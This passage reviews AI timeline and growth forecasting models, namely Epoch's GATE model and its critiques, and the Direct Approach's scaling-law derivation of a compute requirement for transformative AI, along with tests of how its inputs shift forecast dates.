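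The two results imply different conditions for progress to accelerate. If compute and labour are substitutes, the condition is still that λ/φ exceeds 1. If they are complements and compute is fixed, progress accelerates only if φ is below zero, meaning ideas get easier to find as the technology improves. Even a fixed number of human researchers would then produce accelerating progress, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible.

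Whitfill and Wu's data can't settle which version is right. They had only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. They also had no direct figures for research compute, so they applied a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024, when it spent a third as much on research compute as on training, to every company and year. This amounts to assuming that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, even though it is one of the two inputs whose effects they wanted to compare. They acknowledge that their estimate for frontier experiments could therefore be "badly wrong".

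Chan and colleagues also regard the evidence as mixed. Small experiments may reveal little about what works at the frontier, but researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, and AI might get better at this. Time is also a constraint, because a large training run can take three months or more no matter how many researchers there are.

### How GATE works

Davidson sets the growth of AI investment by rule. In GATE, an imaginary planner makes the investment decisions. The planner controls the world economy and, in the basic version, knows in advance how automation will unfold. Each year the planner divides output among consumption, ordinary capital, chips, hardware research and software research, and divides compute between training AI and running it. The planner aims to maximise the value of people's consumption over time, with future benefits discounted at 5% a year.

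In GATE, automation starts at 10% of tasks and reaches 100% at 10³⁶·⁵ effective FLOP. Users set the FLOP gap as a fraction of the distance between the largest training run at the start of 2025 and this requirement. By default, the fraction is 0.55 and the distance is 10.8 orders of magnitude, so the gap is about six orders of magnitude. Raising the training requirement without changing the fraction therefore widens the gap. At a requirement of 10⁴¹ FLOP, the gap is more than eight orders of magnitude. In Davidson's playground, users set the requirement and the gap separately.

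GATE also differs in its research input, which is money, with no separate account of human and AI researchers. It takes λ = 0.4 for research labour from data on Stockfish, a chess program with unusually good records, and derives φ from returns of 1.25 for software and Davidson's 5.2 for hardware. It then multiplies λ by 0.35, because extra spending buys less than a proportional increase in research labour. This lowers the returns to spending to about 0.44 for software and 1.8 for hardware. Davidson's figures were already for spending, so at least for hardware GATE's default is much more pessimistic than the estimate it came from.

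Because the input to research is money, better software speeds up research only by making the economy richer or by leading the planner to spend more. Software progress also slows as efficiency approaches a ceiling, which is 10,000 times the 2025 level by default. A software intelligence explosion, usually understood as a rapid acceleration in software with little change in the rest of the economy, is practically impossible in GATE.

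### What GATE predicts

GATE nevertheless produces very fast economic growth. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that growth can exceed 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of tasks, compared with a recent world average of about 3%. Growth above 30% a year requires automating about 50% to 70% of tasks.

Potlogea and Ho then switched on three optional frictions. One makes the planner underestimate the benefits of research, as a company might if its competitors could copy the results. Another makes the planner unsure how far automation can go, with a 50% chance that it stops at 30% of tasks. The third keeps displaced workers from moving to other tasks. With all three, growth is 12% a year when AI has automated 40% of tasks, and it still passes 30% around full automation. They conclude that bottlenecks matter less than they had expected, and that even a much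 more negative ρ usually doesn't prevent a large acceleration.

Some of GATE's other results are hard to believe. In the default run, the world economy grows by 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho consider extremely unlikely. The planner also invests $25 trillion in AI in 2025, 50 times the $500 billion that OpenAI and its partners had announced for their Stargate data centres. Making the planner underestimate the benefits of research hardly changes this figure. Adding uncertainty about automation lowers AI investment from 24% of world output to about 15%, which is still far above actual investment.

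Potlogea and Ho suggest that investors may expect regulation or heavy taxes, or may know something that the model leaves out, but can't identify the main cause. This weakens their claim about bottlenecks, because heavy investment supplies the chips that run GATE's AI workers, and whatever holds real investors back could also slow growth at a given level of automation. The claim also depends on what one expected, since the three frictions together cut growth substantially.

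Epoch AI's launch announcement, *GATE* (2025), attributes some of the model's unrealistic results to the assumption that AI without a body can replace human labour in every task, when many tasks would need robots. But GATE also leaves out non-AI technological progress, which would make growth faster. In the documentation, Epoch describes the results as conditional forecasts that don't represent its own views, and treats the general patterns as more reliable than the numbers. Epoch also warns that the program may not find the planner's best plan, and suggests changing the inputs slightly to see whether a strange result persists.

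### Two reviews of GATE

The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt wrote in comments published by Epoch AI that GATE's 95th-percentile preset was much less aggressive than his own median expectation. He suspected that no choice of inputs could fix this, though he wasn't sure, partly because he had trouble with the website. His main objection was that the model in effect leaves out superhuman AI, which might do research much faster or better than people and might even find quicker ways to build chip factories. He also noted that GATE has no separate category for experiments, although he believed they used more compute than training.

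The economist Ben Golub was more favourable in his review, also published by Epoch AI. He praised GATE for distinguishing software improvements, which make every existing chip more useful, from hardware improvements, which affect only new chips. But he considered the fixed ρ a significant limitation. AI that handles routine work may at first make experienced employees more valuable and later supervise or replace them, so the relationship between human and AI work would change during the period GATE simulates. Golub thought many of the qualitative results might not hold if ρ changed over time or varied widely across the economy. For example, if ρ rose from −0.65 to −0.2 when AI had automated half of all tasks, the upper limit on the increase in labour would rise from 5.8-fold to 64-fold, even if AI automated no more tasks.

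## Epoch's Direct Approach and the inputs that move its dates

Davidson's model and GATE both take a training requirement as an input. Epoch's Direct Approach tries to calculate one from how quickly language models improve as they grow. It uses the idea behind Alan Turing's imitation game. If an expert can read a whole scientific paper without being able to tell whether a scientist or a language model wrote it, the model can presumably do the scientist's job. Barnett and Besiroglu (2023), in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, summarise this as "indistinguishability implies competence". Epoch chose science because it thinks automating science is the most likely way for software alone to become transformative, that is, to bring change comparable to the industrial revolution once widely used.

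A model's k-performance is the average number of tokens (words or parts of words) that a judge must read to reliably tell its work from an expert's. The measure also applies to other tasks, such as chess. If a grandmaster needs 250 moves to tell a chess program from a human grandmaster, the program will pass for human in almost any single game, because most games end sooner. Human judges miss much of the available evidence, so Epoch adds a slowdown factor, which is how many times more text a human needs than an ideal judge who knows exactly how likely the expert and the model were to write each token.

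### From prediction error to compute

The calculation starts with a formula that DeepMind fitted to about 400 language models in 2022. Researchers call it the Chinchilla scaling law, after the model DeepMind built to test it:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, or the model's average error in predicting the next token of human text. N is the number of model parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and A, B, α and β are fitted constants. E is the error that even a perfect predictor would make, because human writing isn't fully predictable. The other two terms add up to the excess loss, which shrinks as the model and its training data grow.

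The excess loss is also the average amount of evidence an ideal judge gets from each token. To go from even odds to 90% confidence, the judge needs odds of nine to one, and the natural logarithm of nine is about 2.2. The judge reaches the wrong verdict one time in ten, which lowers the average to about 1.76. Therefore:

k-performance ≈ slowdown factor × 1.76 ÷ excess loss

Barnett and Besiroglu write at one point that k-performance scales with the inverse of the slowdown, but their equations imply that it is multiplied by the slowdown. A judge who gets a tenth of the evidence from each token needs ten times as many tokens.

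Training takes about 6 × N × D FLOP. If developers divide their compute optimally between a larger model and more data, the excess loss falls in proportion to compute^(−αβ/(α+β)). With DeepMind's values of 0.34 for α and 0.28 for β, the exponent is about −0.15. Ten times as much compute therefore cuts the excess loss by only 30%, and the model can pass for human in texts about 42% longer.

An average scientific paper has about 5,600 tokens, and Epoch's internal poll put the threshold for transformative AI between 2,000 and 222,000 tokens, with a geometric midpoint of about 21,000. The median slowdown factor is 53, so at that midpoint an ideal judge would need about 400 tokens to tell the model's text from human writing. That requires an excess loss of 0.0044, which takes about 10³⁵ FLOP to reach. (Epoch's page prints A as 306 where DeepMind's figure is 406, but this changes the compute estimate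 only about twofold.) Chinchilla's own excess loss was about 0.25, and by the same formula a typical human judge would recognize its text as machine-written after about 380 tokens. The estimate extends the scaling law across 11 orders of magnitude of compute beyond Chinchilla.

The derivation also treats language as a "stationary ergodic process", which roughly means that its statistics don't drift and a long enough sample represents the whole. Barnett and Besiroglu acknowledge that real languages don't behave this way. In *Review of Epoch's Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, Sempere (2023) finds the approach elegant but wonders whether this assumption fails for texts that contain new discoveries.

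He also objects that a model might write convincingly for pages and then write something no person would. The scaling law could miss this, because the loss measures how well the model predicts human text, while the judge reads text written by the model. A rare absurdity barely raises the loss, but it lets the judge identify the model at once.

### Why the result is an upper bound

A system can be competent without being indistinguishable from a person, just as a Go program can beat every human player and still make moves that show it is a program. AI might also transform the economy without first automating science. The 10³⁵ FLOP figure therefore estimates the compute needed for one sufficient route, and other routes may need less. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, 6% of mathematics preprints in August 2026 credited AI with a substantial research contribution. That is far from automating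 science, but the largest training run in Epoch AI's records used about eight orders of magnitude less compute than 10³⁵ FLOP, before allowing for better algorithms.

The slowdown factor makes the bound less secure. With the central values, a model counts as able to do science even though an ideal judge would recognize its writing as a model's within 400 tokens, or a few paragraphs. The judge might be detecting a harmless habit of style, or faulty reasoning that human readers tend to miss. If it is faulty reasoning, papers that convince human readers won't advance science, and the true requirement could be higher than the "upper bound".

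Epoch AI adjusts the estimate in two ways. First, because training runs of about 10²⁵ FLOP had not produced transformative AI, Epoch uses a statistical update that lowers the probability of values just above 10²⁵ as well as those below it. Simply deleting the values below 10²⁵ would leave those just above it as likely as before. Second, because the result is an upper bound, Epoch multiplies its distance from 10²⁵, in orders of magnitude, by 5/7, which turns 10³⁵ into about 10³². Epoch thinks the unadjusted bound is probably no more than a few orders of magnitude too high if models of the current type remain dominant.

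### The threshold and the slowdown factor

Excess loss falls slowly as compute grows, so small changes in what a judge can detect have large effects on the compute required. A threshold ten times longer requires an excess loss ten times smaller, which takes about 6.5 orders of magnitude more compute, or 4.7 after the 5/7 scaling. Dividing the slowdown factor by ten has the same effect, because only the ratio of the two inputs matters. Before scaling, the requirement varies by 13 orders of magnitude across Epoch's 80% range for the threshold and by about 12 across its range for the slowdown factor.

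Both ranges come from polls of Epoch's staff. Barnett and Besiroglu propose measuring the slowdown factor with an experiment in which volunteers reveal a text one word at a time and stop when they are 90% sure who wrote it. The factor is the number of words they need divided by the number an ideal judge would need. Sempere doubts that a constant factor describes people well, since judges who knew they were too cautious could correct for it. He suspects that people also misread some evidence, and so sometimes update in the wrong direction.

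Convergence Analysis' *Now THIS is forecasting* (2024) tested both inputs in Epoch's interactive model, which then had a median date of 2033. The middle column below is calculated from the midpoint of each range.

| Setting | Rise in requirement after scaling (OOMs) | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Default (slowdown 6.6 to 433) | 0 | 2033 |
| Slowdown 5 to 100 | 1.8 | 2039 |
| Threshold ten times longer | 4.7 | 2057 |
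| Slowdown 2 to 5 | 5.7 | 2076 |

(The post describes the last test as an increase in the slowdown factor, but the numbers it gives are for a decrease.) The first 1.8 orders of magnitude delay the median by six years, while the last one delays it by 19. By then, spending and algorithms are close to the ceilings that Epoch sets for them. Changes in the other direction have much less effect, and Convergence Analysis couldn't get a median earlier than 2025, because the update on past training runs makes very low requirements unlikely.

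### The corrected scaling law

In April 2024, Epoch researchers tried to replicate DeepMind's fit. They couldn't get the original data, so they read the points off a published graph and found that DeepMind's formula didn't fit those points. The formula also implied that a model of Chinchilla's size should train on about 70 tokens per parameter, though DeepMind had used about 20. DeepMind's margins of error were so narrow that it would have needed about 600,000 data points to justify them.

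Epoch's new fit raises β from 0.28 to 0.37, so excess loss falls faster, and a tenfold longer threshold adds about 5.6 orders of magnitude to the compute requirement instead of 6.5. Convergence Analysis put the new values into Epoch's Python notebook, where the median requirement fell from 10³⁶ to 10³⁴ FLOP and the median date moved from 2054 to 2044. The notebook starts from a much later date than the interactive model's 2033 because it is a different version of the model, so one can't simply take ten years off the interactive model's date.

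The correction is uncertain. Epoch left out five outlying points, and including them raises β to 0.45, which moves the dates earlier again, and makes B about 12,500, with a standard error of about 61,600. Uncertainty about the exponents can matter nearly as much as uncertainty about the judge. In Epoch's simulations, β has a standard deviation of 0.05. Lowering β by that much from DeepMind's value, with the other constants fixed, raises the requirement from 10³⁵ to 10³⁹ FLOP.

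### From compute to dates

Epoch turns the requirement into a date by projecting the same three factors as Davidson (spending, chip quality and algorithmic efficiency) and multiplying them. Transformative AI arrives in the first year when the product exceeds the requirement. Each simulation draws its own growth rates and ceilings. For algorithmic efficiency, Epoch starts from the growth rate measured in computer vision and cuts it by a median of one third.

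Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute tested these growth rates with numbers from a 2022 tournament, in which 80 superforecasters (people with strong records in earlier forecasting contests) and 89 experts made predictions about catastrophic risks. About a third of the experts who answered the relevant questions worked in fields other than AI or existential risk. Hadshar and the institute replaced three of Epoch's inputs with the forecasters' figures and kept the rest:

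| | Epoch's default | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of largest run | $60 million | $60 million | $35 million |
| Growth in spending per year | 34% to 91% | 6% to 20% | 6% to 11% |
| Algorithmic progress (OOMs per year) | 0.21 to 0.65 | 0.15 to 0.23 | 0.09 to 0.20 |
| Median date from the model | 2036 | 2052 | 2065 |
| Model's probability by 2070 | 76% | 65% | 53% |
| Forecasters' own probability by 2070 | – | 16% | 3.75% |

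Growth in spending made the most difference, closely followed by algorithmic progress. The forecasters had reasons to expect slow growth. Training costs seemed to have levelled off near $10 million, technology companies were cutting budgets, and good training text looked scarce. One team expected GPT-4 to be not much larger than Chinchilla, but Epoch estimates that GPT-4 used about 35 times as much training compute as Chinchilla.

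The spending forecasts have proved too low. Growth of 11% a year, the top of the superforecasters' range, would raise spending on a training run from $35 million in 2024 to about $530 million by 2050. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, released in July 2025, cost about $500 million to train.

The same forecasters underestimated AI progress more generally. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to the outcomes that occurred on four AI benchmarks, and experts gave 24.6%. But accuracy on short-term questions had no clear relationship with beliefs about long-term risks, so these misses don't show that 3.75% is too low. Individual forecasters also failed to beat a simple extrapolation of current trends. This mildly supports Epoch's method,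 although extrapolation did well partly because many questions concerned things that change slowly.

The gap between 3.75% and 53% has several possible causes. The forecasters' survey defined the arrival of transformative AI as a year in which world GDP exceeds its previous peak by more than 15%, while Epoch's date is when someone could afford to train the system. Growth that fast might come much later, or never. The 53% also depends on Epoch's training requirement, which a forecaster would have no reason to accept if they doubted that imitating scientists would be enough or that the scaling law would hold that far.

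Epoch AI says that the model's results illustrate what well-informed extrapolation predicts and are not its authors' "all-things-considered views." Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* gives a 47% chance of transformative AI before 2043, whereas the interactive model's default median has been 2036 or earlier in each version described here. Sempere describes the result as a conditional forecast of an upper bound and would have liked Epoch to say so more prominently.

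### Revisions and the cost of training

The interactive model's median date was 2036 in the Forecasting Research Institute's test, 2033 in Convergence's, and is 2029 on Epoch AI's current page. In July 2023 Epoch replaced a staff poll on algorithmic progress with the computer vision estimate, and adjusted the compute requirement to account for it being an upper bound. That October it revised algorithmic progress again and raised the assumed annual growth in spending from 34–91% to the current 146–246%. The change log has no explanation for the move from 2033 to 2029. According to its last entry, from March 2024, Epoch had switched off the interactive controls, though the code is still public.

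The new range for spending growth appears only in the page's main text. The technical appendix still has the old range, with a mean of 62.7% a year, and an even older figure for algorithmic progress. After five years, a training budget growing at the middle of the new range would be about 20 times as large as one growing at the old mean.

Both ranges trace back to Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems*, which covered 124 systems published between 2009 and 2022. Costs rose by 0.49 orders of magnitude a year across all of them, or about threefold, but by only 0.2 among the largest systems since 2015. Epoch first used the slower trend, then decided that the full sample was a sounder guide. This was a surprising choice for a forecast about the largest runs, but later data support it:

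- Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, found that the cost of the most compute-intensive models had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, an increase of 140%. This is just below the new range and well above the old one.
- Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, puts current growth at 3.5-fold a year, or 250%, just above the new range.
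- On Epoch AI's cost estimates, the increase from GPT-4 in March 2023 to Grok 4 in July 2025 works out at about threefold a year.

The $61 million that Epoch assumed for 2023 would grow to about $530 million in 2025 at the middle of the new range, and to about $160 million at the appendix's mean. The first figure is close to Grok 4's estimated cost.

Other parts of the forecast are out of date, and updating them would delay it. The update on past training runs stops at 10²⁵ FLOP, but Grok 4 used about 50 times as much. The model's 10th percentile is 2025, a year that passed without a change comparable to the industrial revolution. Other things being equal, conditioning on this evidence would remove the earliest dates and make the median later.

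### No feedback from AI to research

In the Direct Approach, unlike in Davidson's model, an AI system that falls just short of the requirement does not speed up progress toward it. Spending, chips and algorithms follow their own trends until they near their ceilings, regardless of what AI can do by then.

This matters most in simulations with a high requirement. Epoch caps spending on a single run at a share of world output, with a median of about 0.14%, or $165 billion. (Anthropic's spending on all its compute was close to $40 billion a year in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI.) At threefold growth, spending on the largest run would reach that cap around 2030 and could then grow only as fast as the world economy, at about 2% a year. Algorithmic gains stop at about five orders of magnitude in the median case. Simulations that haven't met the requirement by the early 2030s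 can therefore take much longer to reach it. The current forecast gives transformative AI a 57% chance by 2030 and 85% by 2050, but its 90th percentile is 2084.

Faster spending growth makes the median date earlier but shifts these slow cases less, because it doesn't change the caps. Epoch AI accepts that extrapolative models can overstate the chance of especially long timelines compared with models that include feedback. The Direct Approach also can't estimate takeoff speed, because it has only one milestone.
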